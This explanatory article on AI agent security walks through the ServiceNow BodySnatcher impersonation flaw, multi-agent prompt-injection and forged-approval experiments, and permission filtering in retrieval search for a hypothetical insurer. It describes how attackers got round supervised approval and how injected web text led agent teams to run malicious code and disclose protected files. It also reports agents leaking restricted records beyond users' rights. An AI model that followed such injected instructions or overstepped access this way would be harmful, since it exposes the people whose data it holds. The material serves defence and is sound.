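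The flaw began with Virtual Agent, a chatbot that is older than Now Assist and follows fixed workflows called topics. Employees can use it from other services, such as Slack or Microsoft Teams. For each message, ServiceNow must identify both the service that sent it and the person using that service. The service identifies itself with a fixed secret. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person to a ServiceNow account.

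ServiceNow later added connections of this kind for AI agents. Every customer's installation used the same secret, so anyone who learned it could use it against any company with the connections switched on. Auto-linking also required only an email address. A caller with the secret and an administrator's email address could hold a conversation as that administrator without a password or multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from the user's phone.

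Costello considered these faults fairly minor by themselves. An outsider could send the support staff a message in an administrator's name, which might help them commit fraud. But the replies went to an address the outsider did not control.

The faults became critical because Virtual Agent could also start AI agents. ServiceNow's separate interface for outside agents required an account. It converted each request into Virtual Agent's format and put it in Virtual Agent's queue. An outsider could avoid the account check by sending a request in the same format through Virtual Agent's own interface. An internal topic then ran the requested agent if it was active and the impersonated user had permission to call it. The agent did not have to be deployed to a channel.

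For the demonstration, Costello used an example agent that ServiceNow supplied to every customer. It had the same name as the record editor in the two-ticket test and could create records in any table. User accounts and their roles are records too, so he had the agent create an account and make it an administrator. He then reset the new account's password and logged in.

The record-creating tool was in supervised mode, so the agent asked for approval before creating the account and again before assigning the role. Costello could not see either question, because the replies went to the other address. He waited a few seconds each time and sent an approval. The platform had already accepted him as the administrator, so it treated his approvals as the administrator's.

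Supervised mode therefore depends on the platform knowing who is approving. It could have stopped BodySnatcher if the platform had sent the approval request to the real administrator through a separate channel, such as a phone app, and accepted an answer only through that channel. Approval can also fail between agents, and researchers have tested forged approvals in several agent frameworks.

### The patch and the settings that remained

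AppOmni reported BodySnatcher on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October and emailed its customers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most of the installations it hosts and gave patches to its partners and to customers who host the software themselves.

The public catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026. According to The Stack, ServiceNow told Costello that it had waited to give self-hosted customers time to patch. Its earlier advisory was behind a customer login. The delay seems defensible because the secret was the same everywhere, so publishing the details would have exposed any company that had not yet updated.

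| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | Up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

These are AppOmni's version numbers. MITRE's record starts the affected range for Now Assist AI Agents at 5.0.26, but a company still running 5.0.24 or 5.0.25 would be wise to follow AppOmni's numbers. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. In January, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation.

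ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent, which stopped the attack Costello demonstrated. But AppOmni warns that companies could recreate the same weakness in their own connections and agents. A connection that still linked accounts by email address alone would be vulnerable to anyone who stole the new secret.

MFA would have stopped the attack at the point of impersonation. ServiceNow lets customers require it for any connection, but this takes both a change to the account-linking setting and a linking script that carries out the check. An administrator who changed only the setting could leave the connection as open as before.

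Customers can also build agents as powerful as the one ServiceNow removed. AppOmni recommends that companies review new agents before they are used and switch off those they no longer need. ServiceNow's management software can require approval for new agents and flag any that have been inactive for 90 days. Switching off unused agents is particularly worthwhile because an outsider using BodySnatcher could run an active agent even if no channel offered it. Separate teams would not have helped, because the outsider chose the agent directly, without going through the Orchestrator.

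A comparison of the main safeguards shows that Costello's two findings call for different defences. The entries are inferences from how the two attacks worked, except for the supervised mode that Costello encountered in BodySnatcher.

| Safeguard | Agent discovery | BodySnatcher |
|---|---|---|
| MFA when linking accounts | No effect, since the administrator was genuine | Stops the impersonation |
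| Separate teams | Keeps the ticket reader from finding the record editor | No effect, since the outsider named the agent directly |
| Human approval | Gives the real administrator a chance to refuse | Failed, because the outsider gave the approval |
| Role filtering | Stops the copying if it removes the right to edit tickets | Stops the new administrator account if it removes the right to assign roles |

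Of the four, only role filtering could help in both cases, because it reduces what the agent can do even when the platform has accepted the caller as an administrator. An impersonator could still have done whatever the agent's approved roles allowed, which could include reading confidential records.

### A seized router at the insurer

The insurer has a weakness much like BodySnatcher if the analyst authenticates the router by its service credential and accepts the customer number without checking it. The credential corresponds to ServiceNow's shared secret, and the customer number to the email address.

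Restricting each of the analyst's searches to the chunks that the named person may read protects against a hijacked router as long as ordinary code fills in the customer number. If the router fills it in instead, an attacker who controls the router can name each of the 500 customers in turn and collect all 10,000 private chunks. If the analyst also accepts staff identities from the router, the attacker can name a claims handler and gain access to all 12,000 chunks at once. In both cases, the filter would apply the rule correctly but use the permissions of someone who had not made the request.

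An attacker using BodySnatcher needed only the shared secret and did not have to break into a router. Suppose a supplier sold the insurer's system to 100 companies of the same size and built the same credential into every copy. Anyone who extracted it from one copy and could connect to the other companies' analysts could reach 1.2 million chunks. Separate credentials would limit the loss to one company's 12,000 chunks. They would not protect that company from someone who had taken over its router, because the router must hold a working credential.

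The insurer could reduce the loss by having the analyst reject staff identities in any request from the public router. Claims staff would instead use a separate program on the internal network. This would put the 2,000 shared notes out of the attacker's reach but leave the 10,000 private chunks exposed. Similarly, if ServiceNow had refused to link administrators' accounts to outside callers, it would have blocked Costello's demonstration, but attackers could still have impersonated ordinary users. Protecting the private chunks requires proof of identity that the router cannot produce by itself, such as a delegated token.

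A later ServiceNow flaw shows that attackers do seize systems of this kind. According to SC Media's *Critical ServiceNow AI flaw exploited days after patch release*, the flaw let an outsider run code on the platform without logging in. ServiceNow released patches on 13 July 2026, and researchers confirmed the first attacks on 17 July. ServiceNow had protected the installations it hosts soon after it received a report of the flaw in April, so the flaw mainly endangered companies that run the software themselves. One security specialist said many of these companies take weeks to finish installing a patch.

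Attackers who can run code on a platform that hosts both agents may be able to read the records directly, without sending the analyst a request. Even a perfect check on messages between the agents would not prevent that. For the split to offer any protection when the router is seized, the insurer would have to run the analyst and the database on machines separate from the router's, with credentials that the router's machine does not hold.

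## Checking requests between agents: a test of four frameworks

Running the analyst on its own machine does little against a hijacked router, because the router's requests arrive over the connection that the insurer set up for them. Code on the analyst's side has to decide which requests to carry out. In Costello's two-ticket test, no check took into account that an ordinary user had written the ticket. Researchers have built small systems with similar gaps and retested some of them with a check between the agents, which gives a better idea of how much such a check helps.

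### Systems that comply when their agents refuse

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that a group of agents can do things its members would refuse to do separately. They used three frameworks (software kits for building agents and passing work between them): AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the main test, a user asked the system to open a web page that an attacker had written. The page imitated an error report and led the agents to download and run a file. In the typical set-up, the agent that read the page passed the false report to an orchestrator, which then chose an agent that could run code.

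Averaged over the models, the attacker's code ran in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Older kinds of injection succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran the code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of attempts. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning people not to run it, and a third agent ran it.

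The method worked because the orchestrator relied on a status report that the attacker had written. Triedman and colleagues call the agents in between confused deputies because they turn a stranger's request, received as web text, into a trusted agent's report. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are long out of date, so the percentages would probably be different today. The design problem is still relevant because testing each agent's resistance to injection doesn't show how the agents will behave together.

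### A delegation hidden in a project summary

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests twelve attacks on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, all running GPT-4o mini. It matches the attacks to a list of the ten main security risks for AI agents from OWASP (2025), an open project that publishes security guidance. An attack counted as successful only if the forbidden action took place, not if an agent merely proposed it.

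In E11, the experiment closest to the insurer's case, a reading agent processed a project summary and a reporting agent wrote the final report. Only the reporting agent could open files. The attacker had hidden a delegation in the summary that named an action and a protected file, gave a reason and claimed an administrator's authority. The reading agent copied these details into a structured handoff, a record with a separate field for each. Nothing checked the handoff, and in all four frameworks the reporting agent opened the file and disclosed its contents in the report.

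A protected version added an authorization stage, which checked whether the delegating agent was allowed to delegate that action. The agent was not, so the stage removed the action and the file path from the handoff. The system also either removed the reporting agent's file-reading tool or replaced the agent with one that had no such tool. No agent opened the file in any of the four frameworks.

A better model might have ignored the delegation in the unprotected version. The protected version depends much less on the model, because an agent with no tool for opening files can't open one, however badly it misreads the text. Removing the tool is probably the more reliable of the two measures, since a file name could still reach the agent in the summary. The structured format gave no protection on its own, because the attacker still chose what went into the fields.

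At the insurer, checking only which agent sent a request would be too weak, because the router is allowed to request any customer's records. The analyst has to check each request against what the logged-in customer is allowed to see.

### Forged approvals and displayed identities

E12 tested a forged approval. An executor agent was supposed to create a file only with a trusted reviewer's approval. The attacker's message was openly marked as untrusted, but it claimed that the reviewer had approved the action and included an invented request number and authorization level. In all four frameworks, the executor relied on this text and created the file. In BodySnatcher, ServiceNow's platform similarly accepted an email address as proof of an administrator's identity.

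In the protected version, a separate reviewer examined each request and issued a record listing the approved action, the filename and the request number. A coordinator checked these fields before the executor could act, and the forgeries failed in all four frameworks. This check works only if the attacker can't create the records. If the router's model could write them, an attacker who hijacked it would fill in the correct fields instead of writing a false sentence.

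Signing messages solves part of this problem. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that signatures cut the success rate of injections between agents from 31% to 2.8% in a six-agent system. A signature shows which agent sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. But if an attacker hijacks the router's model, the router's code still works and would add a valid signature to any request the attacker gets the model to write.

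Newer models also give too much weight to claimed identities. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested eight orchestrating models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each with four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal. Even when another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. Swapping labels that showed whether a sub-agent came from the orchestrator's own model family made the orchestrator obtain the risky response nearly three times as often. Of three defences, hiding the labels helped most consistently. These labels described models, not job titles, but the result is a good reason to have code check identities instead of a model.

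### Free text from a restricted agent to a privileged one

Two more experiments by Lazer and colleagues tested whether it helps to keep powerful tools away from the agent that reads untrusted text. In E5, a decoder with no access to files turned an encoded message into plain text, and the system automatically passed that text to an executor that could create files. In three frameworks, the executor followed the decoded instruction and created the expected file. In LangChain, it also created a file, but with the wrong name because of a decoding error.

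In E8, a planner that could only read maintenance requests wrote free-text instructions for an executor that could run operating-system commands. One request was for a connection that would have given an outsider control of the machine. The planner wrote the command and the executor received it, but a filter recognised the type of command and blocked it in all four frameworks.

The insurer's router resembles the planner, but a filter like E8's would help less there, because a request for customer 340's medical report looks the same whoever sends it.

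E1 and E2 show that an agent can read a secret file and still give a harmless final answer. The agent had to summarise a project report. It also had a tool that it didn't need for the task and that could read a secret file. The attacker's instructions were in the user's request in E1 and in a retrieved document in E2. Three of the four wordings of these instructions failed in all four frameworks. The fourth presented the secret file as part of a delegated audit needed for a complete summary, and agents in LangChain, LangGraph and OpenClaw opened it. AutoGen's agent didn't open it, and no agent disclosed the secret.

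Once the file was open, only the model's wording kept the secret out of the answer. In E11, the same model disclosed a protected file in its report. The insurer should therefore count any case where the analyst's model receives a chunk that the customer may not read as a failure, even if the answer leaves it out.

### How far the results apply

The agreement between the four frameworks is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lazer and colleagues built the same unchecked handoff in each and used the same small, older model throughout. The failures may owe more to that design and model than to the frameworks. The researchers also don't report how many times they ran E11 or E12. The protections were custom checks in LangChain, fixed routes in LangGraph, a supervising agent in AutoGen and restrictions on what agents could do in OpenClaw. The researchers wrote some of these themselves, so a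 company that installs one of the frameworks shouldn't assume that it comes with the protection.

The study did not thoroughly test login credentials, enterprise identity systems or external policy engines, which many companies would use to check requests between agents. It covers a hijacked router, but assumes that the attacker has no stolen credentials and has not broken into the machine.

The model's age matters less than it might, because Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found a related failure in ten models, most of them much newer. They simulated office work in which an assistant passed an employee's request to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached an employee who had no right to it. The rate ranged from 11.1% to 100% across models and was 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The specialist had a way to check what the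 employee was allowed to see, but did not use it in any run.

The models seem to have relied partly on their own judgement of what was sensitive. In the 30 runs with personnel records, pay never reached the employee, but performance ratings did in 21. The assistant passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures, so it added little protection. Ma and colleagues then changed the system so that each request carried the employee's verified permissions. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted information reached the employee, who still received an answer every time. This design is closer to what the insurer needs than the check in E11, because it applies the person's access rights instead of the agent's.

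### Two typed requests for the insurer

Code can check a request against a customer's rights only if it can determine what the request is for. This is difficult when the router sends a paragraph of free text, since one sentence may concern the customer's policy and the next a neighbour's claim. A typed request is easier to check because it has a fixed name and a few fields, each of which accepts only certain values.

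*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls a design of this kind the action-selector pattern. The model turns a customer's message into one of a few actions the developers have written, and the results don't go back to the model. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let an agent that reads untrusted text send a privileged agent only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry a sentence of instructions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* also recommends fixed formats between agents, but warns that they don't remove the risk completely.

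The insurer could start with two requests:

| Request | Field | Who fills it in | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check coverage | Customer | The router's code, from the login session | The customer who is logged in |
| Check coverage | Policy | The router's model | Home, motor, travel or health |
| Check coverage | Cause of loss | The router's model | One of 12 causes, such as fire, theft or escape of water |
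| Report claim status | Customer | The router's code, from the login session | The customer who is logged in |
| Report claim status | Claim | The router's model | 1 to 9, the claim's position in that customer's own list |
| Report claim status | Detail | The router's model | Current stage, next step or payment date |

When customer 217 asks about a burst pipe, the router's model selects a coverage check with the values "home" and "escape of water". Code on the analyst's side rejects unknown requests, extra fields and values that aren't on the lists, then inserts the accepted values into a search query that the developers wrote in advance. The analyst's model never receives the customer's own words, so the customer can't use them to inject instructions into it.

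The claim field holds a position in the logged-in customer's list of claims, such as "2" for the second claim, because a real claim number would let a hijacker try other customers' numbers. The model can make 4 × 12 = 48 different coverage requests and 9 × 3 = 27 status requests. The developers could test all 75, which they could never do with free text.

The analyst can still reply in ordinary prose if code sends the reply to the customer's chat window without passing it through the router's model. Otherwise, an instruction planted in one of the customer's chunks could hijack the router through the reply.

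### What the check has to compare

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a reimbursement system that checks typed fields. A patient's agent authorised a claim, a hospital's agent forwarded it, and an insurer's agent decided on it. The authorisation specified the maximum amount, the beneficiary, the coverage, the treatment and the permitted action. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including changes to each of these fields.

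In the remaining case, the researchers added the right to approve reimbursements to the rights that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The check accepted this because it covered only the order of the agents and the final destination. An agent that passes on a request should be able to narrow the rights attached to it but never add to them. To enforce this, code has to compare the rights the agent received with the rights it passes on.

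The researchers also gave the hospital's agent the secret key that protected the authorization. The agent raised the maximum from €120 to €9,000 and produced a valid code for the new amount, and the altered authorization passed every check. The same problem would arise at the insurer if the router held the key used to certify the customer's identity. An attacker who seized the router could then send all 75 requests for each of the 500 customers, a total of 37,500 correctly formatted requests. The insurer therefore still needs a delegated token even if it uses typed requests.

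Such checks take little time. The full set of checks in the reimbursement system took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network delays. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which describes a system that also compares each request with the agent's earlier actions, reports 0.24 milliseconds for nearly all of its authorization decisions. The larger drawback was that the agents performed worse on their tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one test setting and 13.9 in another.

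### The questions that no longer fit

How much a company loses by giving up free text depends on the task. Jacob and colleagues tested their method on three agents:

| Agent | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% to 0% | 21.8% to 22.4% |
| Calendar scheduling | 63.0% to 0% | 90.0% to 91.0% |
| Software bug fixing | 98.9% to 0% | 68.3% to 45.0% |

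Scheduling lost nothing because a list of time slots contains almost everything the agent needs. Bug fixing suffered because much of the useful information was in the wording of the bug reports. The insurer's status requests are like scheduling, but its coverage questions are often more like bug fixing.

Suppose customer 217's pipe burst while the house was empty for six weeks. The coverage request has a value for escape of water but no field for an empty house, so the answer could be "covered" even if the policy excludes long absences. The developers could add a yes-or-no field, but each one doubles the number of possible coverage requests. Ten would raise it from 48 to 49,152, too many for staff to review one by one. An "other" option that sends unusual questions to a person would be safer.

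Customers would also get little help with follow-up questions about the reply, such as "why?", because the router's model hasn't seen the reply and neither request is for an explanation. The insurer could allow free text for such questions if the analyst's search covered only the customer's own 20 chunks and the analyst had no tools for sending or changing anything. A customer who hijacked the router would then gain very little, so the strict format is most valuable where the analyst has wider access.

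Valid values can still be wrong. Hidden instructions in an uploaded repair invoice might make the router's model choose "theft" instead of "escape of water", and the customer would get an answer to the wrong question. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception.

Checking the request also doesn't control what the answer contains. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a recipient that is authorised and visible to the attacker. The customer's chat window is such a recipient. Customer 217's coverage check is a permitted request, but if the analyst searches all 12,000 chunks to answer it, the letter about customer 340's burst pipe can come first in the results.

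## Filtering by permission inside the search: the OGX experiment

Customer 340's letter can come first because the search ranks chunks by similarity, regardless of who is asking. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance–authorization gap in *Securing the Agent* (2026). Both work at Red Hat, which helps develop OGX, an open-source server for AI agents formerly known as Llama Stack. They added permission checks to OGX's search and measured what the checks stopped and how much time they added.

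### Relevant and permitted

In Arceo and Narsing's notation, lightly simplified, a secure search returns only this set of chunks:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

D is the whole collection, d is a chunk, q is the question and θ is the minimum relevance. The access policy P returns "permit" or "deny" for a user u and a chunk d. The search returns a chunk only if its relevance to q is at least θ and P permits u to access it.

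In the burst-pipe example, customer 340's letter (0.96) and customer 217's own policy clause (0.80) both pass a threshold of 0.7, but customer 217 may read only the clause. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the letter scores higher than the clause. At 0.9, an unfiltered search would still return the letter but drop the clause.

The insurer's search, like most, returns a fixed number of chunks, so it matters whether the database checks permissions before or after it ranks chunks by similarity. The order would make no difference if the search returned every chunk above a similarity threshold. If the database picks the five closest chunks among those customer 217 may read, it returns five. If it picks the five closest in the whole store and then discards the forbidden ones, it may return none. Both orders keep the letter from the model, but the second may leave the customer without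 an answer.

Many products leave permission filtering to their users. Yalamarthi and Pappachan (2026) write in *Policy-aware Vector Search* that modern vector databases don't fully support access rules specific to each user. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested searches of AI assistants' stored memories. An unrestricted search put at least one forbidden item into 82% of the 100,000 contexts it assembled for the model. When the software checked permission before ranking, none of 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item.

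### Where OGX puts the checks

OGX starts protecting a document when it enters the store. Code attaches the owner's details to the document, and every chunk cut from it gets the same details. At the insurer, each of customer 217's 20 chunks would carry that customer's number, and each of the 2,000 internal notes would carry a label for claims staff.

When a search request arrives, OGX first checks whether the caller may use the store being searched. It then applies attribute-based access control, comparing the labels on individual chunks with the caller's attributes, such as a team or a role, and refusing access unless a rule grants it. If the database can apply this label test while it searches, OGX passes the test to it. OGX also checks the results afterwards, whichever database it is using.

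The language model runs last and receives only the chunks that passed the permission filter. Arceo and Narsing assume that the model may repeat anything it is given, so they don't rely on it to withhold confidential text. Filtering first also lets all customers share one model, which is much cheaper than running a copy for each.

The design must also specify which program runs the agent's loop. In this loop, the agent's model chooses a tool, waits for code to run it, reads the result and may choose another tool before answering. In client-side orchestration, the application that calls OGX runs the loop. In server-side orchestration, OGX runs it, so the application controls the question but not how the search works. At the insurer, the router is the client, and the analyst and its database are on the server side.

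### The two-by-two test

Arceo and Narsing tested both kinds of orchestration, each with and without the filter. They created fictional finance, engineering and legal tenants, which are groups of users whose data the system should keep separate. Each tenant had 100 documents, with some overlap in topic. For each of the four set-ups, they ran 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user searching for engineering documents. They also ran 90 probes containing prompt injections, including fake debugging requests and commands to ignore the model's instructions.

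A probe counted as a leak if the search returned even one forbidden chunk, whatever the model then wrote.

| Who ran the loop | Search | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Mean response time for permitted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Unfiltered | 98–100% | 72 of 90 | 4.2 seconds |
| Client | Filtered | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.9 seconds |
| Server | Unfiltered | 98–100% | 56 of 90 | 7.6 seconds |
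| Server | Filtered | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.9 seconds |

The unfiltered rates are high partly because each probe asked for another tenant's documents, so they don't indicate how often ordinary questions would leak. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, built so that different tenants' documents looked very similar, 52% of queries leaked.

The injection probes leaked less often than the plain ones. Arceo and Narsing attribute the leaks to normal similarity search, which suggests that the injected instructions contributed little. The instructions may even have reduced leaks by making the query less similar to the documents. Someone who wants customer 340's medical report from an unfiltered store could probably get it by plainly describing the report, without a clever attack on the analyst's model.

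The filter's success did not depend on the model, GPT-4o mini, which is now very dated. A model that was easier to trick would also have leaked nothing, because the forbidden chunks never reached it.

The filter stopped every leak even when the client ran the loop, so the case for server-side orchestration is less obvious. Arceo and Narsing argue that a compromised client could skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one, which would bring back the leaks in the first row of the table. They are right only if an unfiltered route exists. A database that accepts no unfiltered searches protects its records whoever runs the loop. Server-side orchestration has other uses, such as controlling tools and stored conversations, but it added about three seconds per answer and, at 25 simultaneous requests, reduced the filtered system's throughput from 4.2 to 2.6 queries per second.

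The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search. Checking the caller's identity with a login server took about 14 milliseconds, finding the tenant's store about 5, and evaluating the access rules less than 1. The model took three to seven seconds to answer through an outside provider, so customers would not notice the delay. On the researchers' own hardware, a small model answered in about 450 milliseconds, and the filter would increase that time by 4%.

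Arceo and Narsing also report that filtering doesn't reduce throughput, but their figures are too noisy to confirm this. At 25 simultaneous requests, throughput with filtering was 4.2 queries per second on the client side, down from 5.4 without it, and 2.6 on the server side, up from 2.2. Variation in the outside model provider's speed could easily account for both differences.

### What the zeros depend on

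The test used a mock login server that matched each token to a tenant. No probe tried to steal a token or pose as another tenant. The experiment therefore shows that OGX applies the right rule once the requester has been correctly identified, but not how that identification would happen. An impersonation attack like BodySnatcher would have defeated the same filter.

Correct identification is the first of four assumptions that Arceo and Narsing state. They also assume that the ownership labels are right and never change, that the model may leak whatever it receives, and that the database applies the filters it is given. Under these assumptions, the design prevents leakage for any query, so the probes mainly checked the code for mistakes. The study excludes attackers who take over the server itself, dishonest staff with access to the machines, and side channels, which are clues such as how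 long a query takes.

The labels may give the insurer more trouble than the code. If a clerk files customer 340's medical report under customer 217, the filter will allow it into customer 217's search results whenever it is relevant. A letter about a collision between two customers' cars needs two owners, or separate chunks for each customer's details. Labels that never change also cause problems when a policy passes to a new holder. If the router can file documents, its model must not choose their labels, or a hijacker could put planted instructions into someone else's file.

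### Before, during or after the search

A database can apply the filter at three points. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) calls them pre-filtering, in-filtering and post-filtering. Pre-filtering finds the permitted chunks first and compares the question only with those. In-filtering checks permission during the search. Post-filtering searches everything and then removes forbidden chunks from the results.

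OGX's test used sqlite-vec, a small database that can't filter during a search, so any check on individual chunks had to come afterwards. To make up for the chunks it would discard, OGX fetched five times as many as it needed, or 25 candidates for five results. The researchers measured recall, the share of the best permitted chunks that the search actually found:

| Chunks in the store | Recall with filtering after the search |
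|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No forbidden chunk got through at any store size, but in the largest store the search found only one in 500 of the chunks it should have. Arceo and Narsing report that databases that can filter during the search keep recall at 1.000 at every size, and recommend using them in real deployments.

The insurer would have the same problem. Leave aside the staff notes and suppose that similarity doesn't favour customer 217's own chunks, which is plausible when thousands of policies and letters use the same phrases. The customer may read 20 of the 10,000 private chunks, or 0.2%. Among 25 candidates, the average number of permitted chunks is

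25 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.05

About 95 questions in 100 would find nothing. Dividing 0.05 by the five chunks wanted gives a recall of 0.01, which matches OGX's figure for a store of that size. The same calculation for a user with 20 permitted chunks gives all four figures in the table.

Fetching more candidates helps, but the search would need 2,500 to expect five permitted chunks. A copy of the pgvector documentation hosted by pgEdge describes the same effect in pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database. When the search uses an approximate index, pgvector filters after scanning it. With the default of 40 candidates, a filter that one row in ten passes leaves only four rows on average. For customer 217, it would leave an average of 0.08. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,000 as a typical upper limit for the number of candidates, which would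 leave customer 217 with two on average. Newer versions of pgvector can keep scanning until they have more results.

*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) expresses the extra search work as an inflation factor, which is the number of chunks in the index divided by the number the user may read. The search has to multiply the number of candidates it keeps by this factor to maintain its recall. For customer 217 and the full store of 12,000 chunks, the factor is 600. A search that normally keeps 25 candidates would need 15,000, which is more than the store contains, so it would have to compare the question with every chunk.

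Filtering during the search can fail when a user may read very little of the data. Most large vector databases use a graph that links each embedding to similar ones, and a search follows these links towards the question. If the search may only follow links between permitted chunks and nearly all chunks are forbidden, the graph breaks into disconnected pieces. *RACORN* (2026) tested this with as little as 0.1% of the data permitted. At that level, recall stayed below 0.03 for two published methods, ACORN-1 and NaviX. RACORN's own method kept recall above 0.95 throughout.

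At 0.1%, however, the simplest approach was the fastest. When the system already had the list of permitted items, comparing the question with each of them was between 6 and 238 times faster than RACORN's method. The insurer is close to this case. An ordinary index on the customer number immediately finds customer 217's 20 chunks, so the database needs 20 comparisons instead of 12,000. Comparing all 20 also finds the exact best five, while the graph search only approximates them.

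Claims staff, at the other extreme, may read all 12,000 chunks, so the filter removes nothing and a normal graph search works well. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) found that when most items pass the filter, post-filtering in pgvector was about as fast as pre-filtering in FAISS, another search library, and sometimes slightly faster. The insurer could reasonably use pre-filtering for customers and a shared graph for staff.

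Studies disagree somewhat about whether filtering after the search is safe. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for RAG systems, cites a study by Namboothiri in which late filtering exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. The late filters in OGX and *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* let none through. The studies may be counting different things, since a search with a late filter always retrieves forbidden chunks, even if the filter removes them before the model runs. Late filtering also didn't reduce recall in the memory study, but each search there had only eight distracting items and room for 20 candidates.

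Late filtering is therefore safe as long as all the code between the database and the filter handles the raw search results properly. A log that records those results, or a cache that stores them for reuse, would contain other customers' chunks. Pre-filtering avoids this because the forbidden chunks never leave the database.

### Row-level security

If the application filters searches, developers have to remember to add the filter to each one. Row-level security moves the rule into the database. At the insurer, developers would write a single rule that a customer's search may return only rows with that customer's number, and PostgreSQL would enforce it on every query, even if a developer forgot about permissions.

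*Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) compared the two arrangements. Two of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's data when the application's own filter had simulated bugs, and none did with PostgreSQL's row-level security. That difference is small, and the leakage rate depended on which bugs the researchers simulated. The better argument for row-level security is that reviewers have one rule to check instead of one for every search in the program.

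According to PostgreSQL's documentation, row-level security rules never apply to superusers or to accounts with a special right to bypass them. They normally don't apply to the table's owner either, unless the owner opts in. If the developers create the tables and the analyst then logs in with the same account, the insurer's rule could be written correctly and still not limit which records the analyst can read.

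The database also needs the customer's identity for each search. The analyst would probably use one database account for everyone, so its code would have to set the customer number before each search. If the code reused a connection without changing the number, it would run one customer's search with another's rights.

Row-level security puts the permission rule in the database, but doesn't determine whether the database applies it before or after the search. Zhong and colleagues use it as their example of filtering after the search, because it worked that way with pgvector's graph index. A company can therefore have perfect isolation and still get almost no results, so the index on customer numbers matters as much as the rule.

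Late filtering inside the database can also leak hidden data. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows that callers who can write flexible queries can work out the contents of records they aren't allowed to see from side effects such as response times. The insurer's typed requests limit this risk because neither the router nor an attacker who compromises it can write database queries.

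Embeddings need the same protection as the text. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an attacker who obtains an embedding can recover roughly what the original passage was about, and access controls on the text don't prevent this if the embeddings are stored elsewhere. With pgvector, PostgreSQL's permissions and row-level security cover the embeddings too. A company that keeps its documents and embeddings in separate systems has to maintain two sets of permissions.

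### Separate indexes

Another approach is to give each group of users its own index, containing only what that group may read. A search then has nothing to filter out and runs quickly. But if several groups may read the same chunk, each of their indexes needs a copy.

Zhong and colleagues measured this trade-off with a million passages from Wikipedia, 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles, where a role is a job such as "claims handler" that carries a set of permissions. They also built HoneyBee, which copies only some of the passages. It starts with one shared index and moves roles into new, smaller indexes until it reaches a memory limit, choosing the moves that save the most search time for the memory they use.

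| Design | Memory, compared with one shared index | Speed, compared with row-level security on a shared index |
|---|---|---|
| One index per role | 3.5 to 7 times | From about the same to more than 6 times as fast |
| One index per combination of roles | 3.5 to 408 times | Usually somewhat faster than one per role |
| HoneyBee, returning 10 results | 1.4 times | Up to 6 times as fast |
| HoneyBee, returning 100 results | 1.24 times | Up to 13.5 times as fast |

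HoneyBee's figures are its best results and come from tests with permissions arranged like a company hierarchy. When the researchers assigned permissions at random, it used 1.9 times the memory and ran only 1.3 times as fast. When users held up to nine roles each, and so could read much of the data, row-level security was about as fast as a separate index for each role.

Han and colleagues report much larger gains from a finer division. Their system, VEDA, first groups the data into blocks according to the exact set of roles that may read it. It then copies or merges blocks within a memory limit, and scans small blocks directly instead of building a graph for them. At query time, it first searches the indexes that the user may read in full. Those results set how close a chunk must be to make the final list, so VEDA can often cut short its search of the mixed indexes. In their tests where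 each user held one role, VEDA was 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee.

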